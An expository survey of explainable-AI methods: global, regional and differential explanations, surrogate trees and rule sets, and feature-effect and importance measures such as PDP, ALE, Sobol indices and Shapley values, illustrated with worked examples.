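# Global explanations of model behaviour, and differential explanations of how a model's logic varies across subspaces of the data

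## What global and differential explanations are

A global explanation of a machine-learning model summarises how the model behaves over its whole range of inputs. A differential explanation describes how the model's logic varies between parts of that range, for instance between patients who smoke and patients who do not. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that develops ways to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. They are needed because many accurate models, such as neural networks, are black boxes, meaning that people can see the input and the output but cannot work out by reading the model how it got from one to the other.

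In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues used records of about 33,000 people from an online health portal. Each record contains a person's features (symptoms, medical history and demographic details) and a label saying whether the person had a diagnosis of depression or was healthy. A neural network trained on these records predicts the label from a patient's features. The researchers imagined a doctor who has to work with this network and asks how it makes predictions for groups of patients who differ in exercise and smoking.

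The doctor's question is about groups, which puts it between the two kinds of explanation that already existed.

### One prediction, or all of them

A local explanation explains a single prediction, such as why a network labelled a patient depressed. LIME, a widely used method, generates artificial cases close to the patient's, runs the network on them and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the outputs. Shapley attributions use a rule from game theory to divide the difference between this prediction and the network's average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its average contribution over all subsets of the other features.

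A global explanation accounts for a model's behaviour as a whole. Sometimes it is a ranking of features by importance. Often it is a surrogate, a simpler model such as a small decision tree or a set of if-then rules, trained to reproduce the original model's outputs. The surrogate of a diagnostic model learns from that model's labels rather than the true diagnoses, so if the model mislabels a healthy patient, a good surrogate does too.

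Fidelity measures how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's outputs. Lakkaraju and colleagues compute it as the share of cases on which the two give the same label. An explanation with a fidelity of 85 per cent on 33,000 patients therefore disagrees with the model on nearly 5,000 of them.

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, fit local and global explanation into a single definition. Their black boxes are networks that predict which of two recipes a person prefers, but the definition is general. Let f be the black box, A a region of the input space and T a candidate from some class of readable models. L(T, f, A) measures how badly T approximates f on A, and Ω(T) measures how complex T is, for example by counting its rules. Then T is an explanation of f on A if

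L(T, f, A) ≤ L\* + ε and Ω(T) ≤ κ,

where L\* is the lowest error that the class of readable models can reach on A, ε is a tolerance and κ is a ceiling on complexity. The explanation is global when A is the whole region on which people intend to use the model. It is local when A contains only the inputs within some distance r of one case.

The error condition is relative, so if every model in the class fits f badly, the best of them still passes, provided it is simple enough. A reader told that a rule set "explains" a network therefore still needs the fidelity figure. The definition also leaves A open, so A can be a small ball around one patient, the entire population, or any region in between.

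### Subspaces and regional explanations

A subspace, which many papers call a region, is the part of the input space that meets stated conditions on features, such as being over 50 and a smoker. The term has a different meaning in linear algebra.

A small artificial model shows why subspaces matter. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use the function

f(X) = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄,

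in which X₂ is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. Someone who wants the effect of X₁ over the whole input space might average the output over the other features. The positive and negative cases then cancel, and X₁ appears to have no effect at all. Inside the subspace where X₂ = 1 its effect is 3x₁, and inside the subspace where X₂ = −1 it is −3x₁. The cause is an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Not every global measure misses it. A score that counts interactions in full does rank X₁ as important, but a single score of that kind gives no sign that the effect reverses.

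Local explanations can have the same problem, even though each concerns a single case. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives an example in which a model's output is a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ when a feature X₆ is negative and a₃X₃ + a₄X₄ when X₆ is positive. For a case with a negative X₆, X₃ does not affect the output. Yet its Shapley value is K · a₃(x₃ − E[X₃]), where E[X₃] is the average of X₃ and K is proportional to the probability that X₆ is positive. This value is generally not zero, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. The calculation covers all subsets of features, and for subsets without X₆ it averages over both signs of X₆, so it includes the half of the model that does not apply to the case.

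Amoukou and Brunel count this as a failure because they hold that a feature should get no credit if it neither affects the output nor depends statistically on a feature that does. Someone who reads a Shapley value as a comparison with the average case may not accept that principle for a single prediction. The mixing is still a nuisance for the doctor, because a smoker's scores can reflect logic that the network applies only to non-smokers.

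A regional explanation is a feature effect or importance score computed only on the data inside one subspace. Herbinger and colleagues define it by dividing the input space into non-overlapping regions, then calculating the effect or importance as usual but restricting every distribution they average over to a single region. In their toy model, splitting on X₂ is enough to recover the two opposite effects of X₁.

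### The term "differential explanation"

Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term "differential explanation" in 2019 for an explanation that faithfully and interpretably describes "how the model logic varies across different subspaces of interest". "Differential" has its everyday sense and does not refer to derivatives. They treat a differential explanation as a kind of global explanation that describes the whole model, subspace by subspace.

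In the MUSE method, an outer condition names the subspace and inner if-then rules give the model's logic there. In an invented example, among patients who smoke and do not exercise, the network labels everyone with insomnia depressed. Among patients who exercise and do not smoke, it labels those with insomnia depressed only if they have also had an earlier episode. "Logic" here means rules that reproduce the model's labels, and the network need not compute anything resembling them.

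The idea of a differential explanation predates the term. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017) already wanted users to explore how a model behaves in different subspaces, such as patients over 50 and patients under 30. They noted that an ordinary surrogate may not answer such a question because the features that interest the user may not appear in it. For example, a decision tree can imitate the depression network well without including smoking. The 2019 paper has the same rule format and optimises the same quantities, but adds experiments on bail and school records. Its conceptual contribution was mainly the term and a clearer statement of the question.

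Regional explanations come from a different line of work, and each describes one subspace. Several of them side by side, such as one for smokers and one for non-smokers, amount to a differential explanation made of curves or scores instead of rules.

### Comparisons of models and contrastive answers

Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, use "differential explanations" in another sense, to mean explanations of what has changed between two versions of a model. They take two classifiers f and g, typically from before and after a retraining, and label each case 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 otherwise. They then train a decision tree on those labels and keep the branches that predict disagreement. In one test, they used synthetic loan applications and artificially shifted the applicants' age, salary and education level before the retraining.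 The tree produced four rules, each requiring a salary above about 170,825 and covering between 1 and 2 per cent of the cases. The two senses are easy to confuse because these rules also pick out subspaces. However, the rules show only where the models disagree and don't explain how either one decides.

Other researchers study the same kind of change under different names. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, call for a "comparative" explainable AI. In their hypothetical example, a language model for medical advice recommends immediate help for 90 per cent of emergency prompts, but for only 20 per cent after its operators change how they prompt it. They argue that explaining the later version alone cannot show what the change did, because any influence found there may have been present before. *Cross-Architecture Model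 Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses the term "model diffing" for comparing two models through their internal representations, which a black box does not give access to. In all of this work the model changes, whereas the doctor has one model and wants to compare groups of patients.

Contrastive explanation is the other source of confusion. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, reports that people rarely want all the causes of an event. They ask why P happened rather than Q. P is called the fact, and Q, the outcome they expected or had in mind, is called the foil. If a program labels a picture as a spider, someone can explain why it did not choose beetle by pointing out that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. In the depression example, a contrastive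 question would be why the network labelled a certain patient depressed rather than healthy. That question is about one prediction, so the answer is a local explanation.

Some contrastive explanations are harder to distinguish from differential ones. The survey takes from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber questions of the form "why does object a have property P while object b has property Q?" For example, a doctor might ask why the network labelled one patient depressed and another healthy. This resembles a comparison of groups, but it starts from two outputs that differ, which a differential explanation doesn't require. The network could label the same share of smokers and non-smokers depressed but use quite different conditions for each group.

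### What the explanations are for

Lakkaraju and colleagues have in mind people who make decisions with a model's help, such as doctors and judges. They say explanations can help these people judge when and how far to rely on the model and look for bias, and can help those responsible for the model see what to repair.

Each of these can depend on how the model behaves in one subspace. A doctor may find the network's rules for older patients medically sensible and its rules for young smokers absurd, and rely on it only for the older patients. If the true diagnoses are known, a table of error rates by group would also show where the network does badly, but not which conditions lead to its errors. In bail decisions, another of the areas from which Lakkaraju and colleagues took data, a judge could check whether the model applies stricter conditions to defendants of one group than to otherwise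 similar defendants of another. A developer who sees an odd rule in one subspace can start improving the model there, perhaps by collecting more records of patients in that subspace.

The 2019 paper offers these reasons as motivation for differential explanations. Its user studies tested whether people could use an explanation to work out what the model would predict. They did not test whether people then relied on a model more wisely, found a bias or fixed a fault.

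### Who chooses the subspaces, and what to compare

Either the doctor or an algorithm can choose the subspaces used to answer the doctor's question. The doctor can choose them by naming exercise and smoking, and MUSE then builds its outer conditions from those features alone. If no features are named, MUSE selects them itself, searching for a description that is faithful, unambiguous and short. Herbinger and colleagues use an algorithm that splits the data where different explanation methods disagree. Amoukou and Brunel group cases for which the same features matter to a similar degree.

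Both ways of choosing subspaces have drawbacks. Subspaces that the user picks are certain to address the user's question, but the model's logic may not change at their borders. If the logic changes with age but hardly at all with smoking, a doctor who compares smokers with non-smokers gets two nearly identical descriptions and doesn't learn where the logic changes. An algorithm can find where it changes, but it may also return groups that mean little to the doctor, or too many groups to keep in mind. This is why Herbinger and colleagues want their regions to be interpretable and few.

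The other decision is what to compare across the chosen subspaces. Lakkaraju and colleagues compare rules, which show combinations of conditions but reduce each feature to a threshold or a category. Effect curves show how the output rises or falls as features vary, usually one at a time. Amoukou and Brunel use importance scores, which are the most compact of the three. These scores can show that sleep matters more to the network's predictions for smokers than for non-smokers, but not whether more sleep makes the label "depressed" more or less likely.

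## Imitating the whole model with a tree or a set of rules

The most direct way to get a readable account of a whole model is to train a surrogate on its outputs. Let f be the black box, 𝒯 a class of readable models such as decision trees, and P a probability distribution over inputs. For a classifier, the best surrogate is the T in 𝒯 that minimises

Pr[T(x) ≠ f(x)] + λ Ω(T), with x drawn from P.

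The first term is the expected disagreement, which is 1 minus the fidelity. Ω(T) again measures complexity, and λ is the penalty per unit of complexity. If Ω counts rules and λ is 0.01, adding a rule improves the objective only if it raises fidelity by more than one percentage point. When the black box outputs a number, such as a predicted exam grade, the squared difference between its output and T's replaces the disagreement. Many methods drop the penalty and limit the size of T instead, as in the definition that Fossemò and colleagues use.

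The choice of P determines how much each disagreement between the surrogate and the model counts, so a surrogate can match the model well on one hospital's patients but poorly on another's.

### TREPAN

A decision tree sends each case through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives a label. When an algorithm learns a tree from data, each test divides the examples, so the algorithm has to choose the tests near the bottom using very few examples. With ordinary data, adding more examples would require finding their true labels. A surrogate tree needs only the black box's labels, and anyone who can run the black box can get those for as many inputs as they like. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced the TREPAN algorithm, which uses the black box to label extra examples.

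TREPAN first runs the network on the training examples and replaces their true labels with the network's. The tree starts as a single leaf. At each step the algorithm expands the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is measured on those cases alone. A leaf that 40 per cent of cases reach, with a fidelity of 90 per cent, scores 0.04. A leaf that only 10 per cent reach, with a fidelity of 50 per cent, scores 0.05 and goes first.

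TREPAN needs a minimum number of cases to choose a test for that leaf, which Craven and Shavlik set at 1,000. If only 60 training examples reach the leaf, it generates 940 artificial cases that satisfy every test on the path to it, and uses the network to label them. It draws each feature's value separately, using that feature's distribution in the training data. Then it finds the single-feature test that best separates the network's labels and tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" test, which a case passes by meeting at least m of n conditions. For the depression network, such a test might be "at least two of insomnia, an earlier episode and no exercise". TREPAN ends a branch when the network very likely gives nearly all the cases there the same label, and stops growing the whole tree at a size limit.

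Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four problems, with a limit of 15 tests per tree. Fidelity ranged from 85.7 per cent, for a network that recognises a type of DNA sequence, to 95.9 per cent, for one that predicts the party of a member of Congress from their votes. The TREPAN trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. On heart disease, the network was right in 84.5 per cent of cases, its TREPAN tree in 81.8 per cent, and a tree from the standard C4.5 algorithm in 71.0 per cent.

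Fidelity weights all disagreements equally, though some matter less than others. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) applied TREPAN to a network that controls lifts by choosing whether to stop at a floor or continue. A tree with only four tests agreed with the network in about 90 per cent of situations. Most of the disagreements occurred where the network's scores for the two actions were about equal, so the tree captured the main structure of the network's policy.

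### Fresh samples at every split

More than twenty years later, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) used the same idea but estimated P more carefully, by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data. Features are independent within each component, but the mixture as a whole can represent some of the dependence between them, such as older patients having higher cholesterol.

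The tests on the path to a leaf reduce to at most one lower and one upper limit per feature, so the cases that reach the leaf fill a box, which is easy to sample from. The algorithm picks a component with probability proportional to the share of P that the component places in the box, then draws each feature from that component's Gaussian, cut off at the limits. An earlier method, born-again trees, drew cases from the whole of P and discarded those that missed the leaf, which deep in a tree was almost all of them.

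With n fresh cases, labelled by the black box, the algorithm chooses the test that most reduces the Gini impurity. For a region C this is

H(C) = Pr[C] · (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²),

which is zero when the black box gives every case in C the same label. Bastani and colleagues prove that as n grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same procedure would build with unlimited samples. The theorem removes sampling error, but it gives no assurance that the limiting tree is close to f. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it picks the best test at each step without looking ahead, and the tree has a fixed size.

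In practice the extra samples helped, though often not by much. The baseline was CART, a standard tree algorithm, trained only on the original training cases with the black box's labels. Each tree was scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and, for two labels, ignores the cases that both the tree and the black box call negative. For a model of prostate cancer, the extracted tree scored 0.900 and the CART tree 0.818. For the other five classifiers in the table, the gain was 0.033 or less.

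Bastani and colleagues also extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk to see how much they varied. With 20,000 samples, two trees had the same test at 67 per cent of corresponding positions on average, against 25 per cent for born-again trees. Since a third of the tests still differed between runs, a reader should not attach much importance to any single threshold.

The diabetes model was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The tree extracted from it classed patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had a diagnosis such as nail fungus or abdominal pain. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing their risk, while patients with no diagnoses may not have known they were in danger. A hospital that used the forest to decide who needs preventive care could therefore pass over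 people because they had already received some. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most important features, and the correlation between abdominal pain and high risk was 0.008 in the whole population but −0.098 within the subgroup. The path to a branch defines a subspace, and the tests below it describe the model's logic there, so an ordinary surrogate tree can sometimes provide a differential explanation even when it was built to explain the whole model.

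### Current work with logic solvers

Some recent work uses logic programming to search for rules. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) uses answer set programming, in which the user describes an acceptable solution and a solver searches for the best one. The method turns the paths through the trees of an ensemble, such as a random forest, into candidate rules, and records each rule's length, accuracy and share of cases covered. The user then sets requirements, for example that no rule may have more than ten conditions or cover less than 2 per cent of cases, and chooses what to maximise. The method needs access to the ensemble's trees, so it does not work on a true black box.

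The resulting rule sets are very short. A random forest that predicts whether people earn over $50,000 yielded about 8,180 candidate rules, of which the solver kept an average of 1.4. These agreed with the forest on 87 per cent of people but identified only a third of those the forest labelled high earners. RuleFit, an older method that combines rules in a linear model, reached 94 per cent agreement and identified 96 per cent of the high earners, but used 358 rules. On the congressional votes, the single rule from the random forest matched the forest in 60 per cent of cases, and its results are consistent with labelling everyone a Democrat. Fidelity is low partly because Takemura and Inoue selected rules for coverage and for accuracy on the true labels, not for fidelity. They note that adding fidelity to the solver's goals might improve it.

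Fossemò and colleagues (2026) treat a neural network that predicts recipe preferences as a black box. They query it on sampled pairs of recipes and pass its answers to ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples. The rules attach penalties to recipes, and the recipe with the lower penalty is the predicted favourite. This suits preferences, which usually involve trade-offs, because a disliked ingredient can count against a dish without ruling it out. ILASP's running time grows exponentially with the amount of data, so they first compress the features with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated features with a few combined ones. They report that this raised fidelity and saved time.

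### Trees, lists, sets and additive models

Trees, ordered lists and unordered sets of rules can all express the same functions, as Lakkaraju and Caruana point out. These forms differ in how much a person has to read to understand one part of the explanation.

In a tree, every case follows exactly one path, and the conditions for a leaf are the tests on the way to it. A decision list is a chain of rules in which the first one that fits decides the label. An invented list for the depression network might be:

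1. If the patient has insomnia and has had an earlier episode, depressed.
2. Otherwise, if the patient exercises, healthy.
3. Otherwise, if the patient is over 50, depressed.
4. Otherwise, healthy.

On its own, the third rule looks like a claim about everyone over 50. In fact it covers only those who do not exercise and who lack insomnia, an earlier episode or both. In general, if cᵢ is the condition of rule i, rule k applies where

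cₖ and not c₁ and not c₂ … and not cₖ₋₁.

A rule with two conditions can fail on either one, so reaching a sixth rule after five of these can involve up to 2⁵ = 32 combinations of failures. Bastani and colleagues saw this difficulty when they tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Only 65 per cent correctly answered a question that required them to see that only the first three lines of a list mattered for patients on arthritis medication. On the corresponding question about a tree, 91 per cent answered correctly, even though the tree was much larger than the list. This result comes from one question about one pair of explanations, but it is consistent with how lists and trees are structured.

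The rules in a decision set have no order, so each rule makes sense by itself. However, two rules with different labels can apply to the same patient, or no rule may apply at all. Lakkaraju and Caruana resolve a conflict in favour of the rule that agrees with the black box more often, and give uncovered cases the label that the black box most often assigns to such cases. A reader who looks at only one rule can be wrong about a patient if another rule overrides it, so their method penalises overlap. Decision sets can also be hard to compute. Bastani and colleagues could not get an earlier decision-set algorithm to run on the diabetes data, which has 384 features.

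Additive models contain no rules. They add up a separate curve for each feature,

T(x) = b + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d),

so a person can read each curve without thinking about the others. For the same reason they cannot represent interactions. Take the function 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄ again, and suppose that the features are independent and X₁ averages zero. The additive model with the smallest squared error is then X₃ + 2X₄, and both X₁ and X₂ have disappeared. A tree can represent the interaction, but a greedy algorithm may not find it. Splitting on X₂ brings no benefit at first because the average output is the same on both sides, and the benefit appears only after a further split on X₁.

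### Where imitation breaks down

High fidelity usually requires a large surrogate. In Craven's experiments, this trade-off was clearest for NETtalk, a task about pronouncing English words, where fidelity kept rising as the tree grew. A tree with few nodes can still be complex. The TREPAN trees for a network that finds protein-coding DNA had only 10 tests on average, but those tests contained 36 conditions, all of which a person has to understand to follow the tree.

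The result also depends on the distribution the inputs are drawn from. Craven compared TREPAN with a version that sampled uniformly, so that rare and common feature values were equally likely. Fidelity on real test cases was considerably worse in three of six problems, because much of the algorithm's effort went to regions with hardly any data. Sampling from each feature's own distribution was better, but it can combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 20 and thirty years of smoking. On a telephone dataset whose features depended heavily on one another, TREPAN did better with no artificial cases. More samples do not correct a poor choice of distribution. The convergence theorem of Bastani and colleagues holds under the input distribution P, so if P describes the wrong population, the tree converges to an explanation for that population.

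For anyone asking about a particular group, the most serious limitation is that the tree may not split on the relevant feature, as Lakkaraju and Caruana noted. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a companion paper, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained random forests on ten random divisions of the data to predict students' grades, and extracted a tree from each forest. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees, and only at the fourth or fifth level. The gap between the forest's average predictions for male and female students was 0.49 points on a 20-point scale in those seven cases and 0.25 in the other three. A feature's absence from the tree therefore suggests that it matters less to the model, but it may still matter.

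In five of the seven trees that used gender, it affected predictions only for students with low grades in another class. In one tree, the affected group contained 39 per cent of students and accounted for 67 per cent of the overall gap. But whether a school gets a tree that shows this depends on how the data are randomly divided. Two-level decision sets avoid this problem by letting the user choose the features that define the groups. Like all surrogates, however, they can match the model's labels while relying on different features.

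### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, people should use an interpretable model from the start instead of explaining a black box after the fact. A hospital could simply replace the black box with a surrogate that always agreed with it. But if the surrogate agrees in only 90 per cent of cases, the doctor does not know for which patients the explanation is wrong.

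The usual reason for keeping a black box in use and studying a surrogate is that the black box is more accurate. Surrogate research offers mixed evidence for this. In the 1995 experiments, networks were 3.0 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, but only 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate than the TREPAN trees extracted from them, so an extracted tree could be used in place of the network. These comparisons also provide little evidence about the better interpretable models developed since. In the diabetes study, the random forest had an F1 score of only 0.24, which makes accuracy a weak reason for keeping it.

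A stronger reply is that many people who need an explanation did not choose the model and cannot replace it. A company may own it and keep its workings secret, or a hospital may already depend on it. A regulator can still query such a model and fit a surrogate to its outputs. Fossemò and colleagues mention a related use, for models whose training data are no longer available. But a regulator without the data has to guess P, and a poor guess brings back the sampling problem that Craven found. Rudin's advice also still applies in full to a hospital that is deciding which model to buy.

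## Summarising the effect and importance of each feature

An analyst can measure directly how a black box's output depends on each feature, without replacing the model with a surrogate. The result is either a curve showing how the output changes with the feature's value, or a single importance score.

The function f(X) = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, from Herbinger and colleagues' *GRANITE*, can serve as an example black box. At first, the four features are independent. X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₁ and X₄ follow a standard normal distribution.

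### Partial dependence and ICE curves

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the output for one case would change if a single feature changed. Write x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ for the values that case i has on every feature except feature j. The curve is then

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾).

A partial dependence plot (PDP) is the average of these curves over all n cases, and shows how the model's average output changes with the feature:

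PDⱼ(v) = E[f(v, X₋ⱼ)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾).

To find the value of the depression network's PDP for age at 50, an analyst sets every patient's age to 50, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the network on the altered records and averages the outputs.

In the example, the ICE curves of X₁ are straight lines, with a slope of 3 where X₂ = 1 and −3 where X₂ = −1. They cancel in the average, as before, so the PDP is

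3v · E[X₂] + E[X₃] + 2E[X₄] = 0

for every v. It is flat at zero, although raising X₁ by 1 moves every prediction by 3.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced ICE plots because the average in a PDP can mask relationships like these. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) show the same problem in real data in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, where they plot the effect of the hour of the day on predicted bicycle rentals. The curves for working days and other days have different shapes, and the PDP represents many of them poorly. ICE curves show that such differences exist, but not which feature causes them. To find out, analysts often colour the curves by a second feature, but this becomes difficult when several features interact.

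*Effector*, a software package for feature effects (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024), measures a feature's importance by how much its average effect curve varies, and its heterogeneity by how far the individual effects spread around that curve. For a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, the hour had an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96. Adding together the average curves for all the features reproduced only 70.3 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions.

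### Main effects and interactions

The functional ANOVA decomposition separates what such curves can show from what they cannot. (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance.) It writes the model as a constant, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to an interaction among all features:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

To calculate the terms, let F_S(x) be the average output when the features in a set S keep their values from x and the analyst masks the others, for example by filling in values from other cases. The constant is F_∅, the average output. Each further term is what remains of F_S after subtracting the terms for all smaller sets inside S:

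f_S(x) = F_S(x) − Σ f_T(x), summed over every T that is a proper subset of S.

In the example, keeping only X₁ or only X₂ leaves an average of zero, so neither has a main effect. Keeping both gives 3x₁x₂, which is therefore entirely an interaction. The main effects of X₃ and X₄ are x₃ and 2x₄, and all other terms are zero.

A PDP shows the constant plus one main effect, so the flat curve for X₁ is correct as a main effect. It is misleading only if someone reads it as the whole influence of X₁.

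When the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total variance. In the example, the total is 14, of which 9 comes from the interaction, 1 from X₃ and 4 from X₄. One curve per feature can reproduce only 5/14 of the variance, or 36 per cent.

### Three choices behind each method

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses the decomposition to classify explanation methods. For a single feature, three choices largely determine the method.

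The first choice is how to mask the features outside S. An analyst can set them to fixed baseline values, draw their values regardless of the features in S (marginal masking), or draw their values from cases that resemble x on S (conditional masking). If the features are independent, marginal and conditional masking are the same.

Next comes the behaviour to score. This gives each set of features a value ν(S), which can be

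- the prediction for one case, F_S(x₀),
- the variance of the predictions, Var[F_S(X)], or
- the negative of the expected loss, −E[ℓ(F_S(X), Y)], where Y is the true outcome and ℓ measures the error of a prediction.

The last choice is how much of the interactions to credit to a feature i. Its pure effect is ν({i}) − ν(∅), the gain from knowing that feature alone, and contains no interactions. Its full effect is ν(D) − ν(D∖{i}), where D is the set of all features. This is the loss from removing the feature when all the others are present, and it includes every interaction that involves i. The partial effect is the Shapley value,

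φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)],

summed over all sets S that do not contain i, with d the number of features. It gives each feature an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. For a case with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the pure effect of X₁ on the prediction is 0, the partial effect is 3 and the full effect is 6.

Computing a pure or full effect requires only two values of ν, but computing an exact Shapley value requires all 2ᵈ, which is over a million for 20 features. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample.

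### Importance from variance and from loss

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from a feature. There are two common versions:

first-order index = Var(E[f(X) | Xⱼ]),
total index = E[Var(f(X) | X₋ⱼ)].

The first-order index is the variance that feature j explains by itself. The total index is the variance that remains, on average, when every other feature is known. Analysts often divide both by the total variance to get shares. For independent features they are the pure and full effects on variance, and the Shapley value lies between them. In the example the three scores are:

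| Feature | First-order index (pure) | Shapley value (partial) | Total index (full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| X₂ | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₄ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 5 | 14 | 23 |

X₄ is the most important feature by the first-order index but ranks below X₁ and X₂ by the other two scores. All three columns describe the same model correctly, so a ranking means little without the name of the score. The gap between the first and last columns also shows which features interact.

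Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. An analyst shuffles the feature's values among the cases and records how much the loss rises:

PIⱼ = E[ℓ(f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ), Y)] − E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X̃ⱼ is the shuffled value. Because shuffling breaks up every interaction that involves the feature, Fumagalli and colleagues class this as a full effect on the loss. With squared error, independent features and a model that predicts perfectly, it is exactly twice the total Sobol index. The factor of two arises because the method scores each shuffled prediction separately, whereas F_S averages them first.

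SAGE divides the model's accuracy among the features. Its scores are Shapley values with ν(S) = −E[ℓ(F_S(X), Y)], so they add up to the reduction in loss from using the whole model instead of always giving the average prediction.

Scores based on variance and on loss can differ sharply when the model is wrong. Suppose the true outcome is 3X₁X₂ + X₃, so the model's term 2X₄ is pure error. X₄ has a Sobol index of 4 because it changes the predictions. Its permutation importance under squared error is 0 because shuffling X₄ leaves the average error unchanged. Its SAGE value is −4 because the model would do better without it. A variance score is more useful here for understanding what drives the model's decisions, since permutation importance would suggest that the model ignores X₄.

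The table places the methods so far in the scheme of Fumagalli and colleagues.

| Method | Masking | Behaviour scored | Interactions credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | marginal | prediction | none |
| ICE curve, minus its own average | marginal | prediction for one case | all |
| First-order Sobol index | marginal | variance | none |
| Total Sobol index | marginal | variance | all |
| Permutation importance | marginal | loss | all |
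| SAGE | conditional in theory, usually marginal in practice | loss | an equal share |

### When features depend on one another

Now let X₄ depend on X₃, so that X₄ is X₃ plus normal noise with variance 1. Marginal masking ignores the connection, and the PDP of X₄ is still 2x₄. Conditional masking gives

E[f(X) | X₄ = x₄] = 2x₄ + E[X₃ | X₄ = x₄].

A high X₄ makes it likely that X₃ is 1, so the conditional curve for X₄ includes part of the effect of X₃. The extra term is tanh(x₄), which rises from −1 to 1. At x₄ = 1, the marginal curve is 2 and the conditional curve is about 2.76. The distortion is larger for X₃, whose marginal curve is x₃ and conditional curve is 3x₃, because X₄ tends to follow X₃ and has twice its weight in the formula. Conditional masking also produces an interaction between X₃ and X₄, although the formula only adds them.

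The marginal curve shows how the function's output changes when only X₄ changes, while the conditional curve shows what output to expect for a case when we know only its X₄ value. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, considers conditional curves, which he calls M plots, of little use for showing a feature's own effect. He compares the problem to omitting a relevant variable from a regression.

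Marginal masking also has the weakness of producing unrealistic cases, as TREPAN's sampling does. In one of Apley's examples, 200 cases lie close to the line x₂ = x₁. To calculate the PDP of X₁ at 0.3, the analyst pairs 0.3 with every observed x₂, including values near 1 that never occur with it. A flexible model such as a regression tree had no training data for those combinations, but its outputs there can dominate the curve.

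Apley's alternative is accumulated local effects (ALE), which averages slopes instead of outputs:

ALEⱼ(v) = ∫ E[∂f(X)/∂Xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz − constant,

with the integral running from the bottom of the feature's range up to v. In practice, the analyst cuts the range into short intervals. For each case in an interval, the analyst runs the model with the feature at the upper end and again at the lower end, keeping the case's other values, and takes the difference. The curve adds up the average differences from one interval to the next. Every artificial case stays close to a real one, and subtraction removes the contributions of the other features wherever they simply add to the output. It is also cheap, at two model runs per case, whereas a PDP with 50 points needs 50.

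The slope for X₄ is 2 everywhere, so ALE recovers 2x₄ without any contribution from X₃. The slope for X₁ is 3X₂, which averages zero, so the ALE curve is as flat as the PDP. ALE therefore handles dependence between features, but the positive and negative slopes for X₁ still cancel unless the data is split on X₂.

The same choice of masking applies to importance scores. If the model predicts perfectly and the loss is squared error, shuffling X₄ among all cases raises the loss by 16. Shuffling it only among cases with the same X₃, which is a form of conditional permutation importance, raises the loss by 8. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, regard this reduction as a serious fault. For a linear model of two features with correlation ρ, conditional masking multiplies each feature's importance by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.95, less than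 a tenth of the importance remains, although changing either feature alone still changes the output by the same amount. Zhu and Apley suggest that Hooker and colleagues, who recommended conditional scores in 2021, may have considered extrapolation the worse problem.

Zhu and Apley also question whether importance scores should add up to the variance of the output. If a model adds two features with equal weights and the features almost always move in opposite directions, the output hardly varies. Scores that sum to its variance would make both features look unimportant, which is dangerous if someone later changes one feature without the other. Zhu and Apley's own score accumulates local effects along many paths through the data and measures how much the resulting curves vary. In their tests, its rankings were close to those of permutation and Shapley scores when the model extrapolated well,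 and more reliable when it did not.

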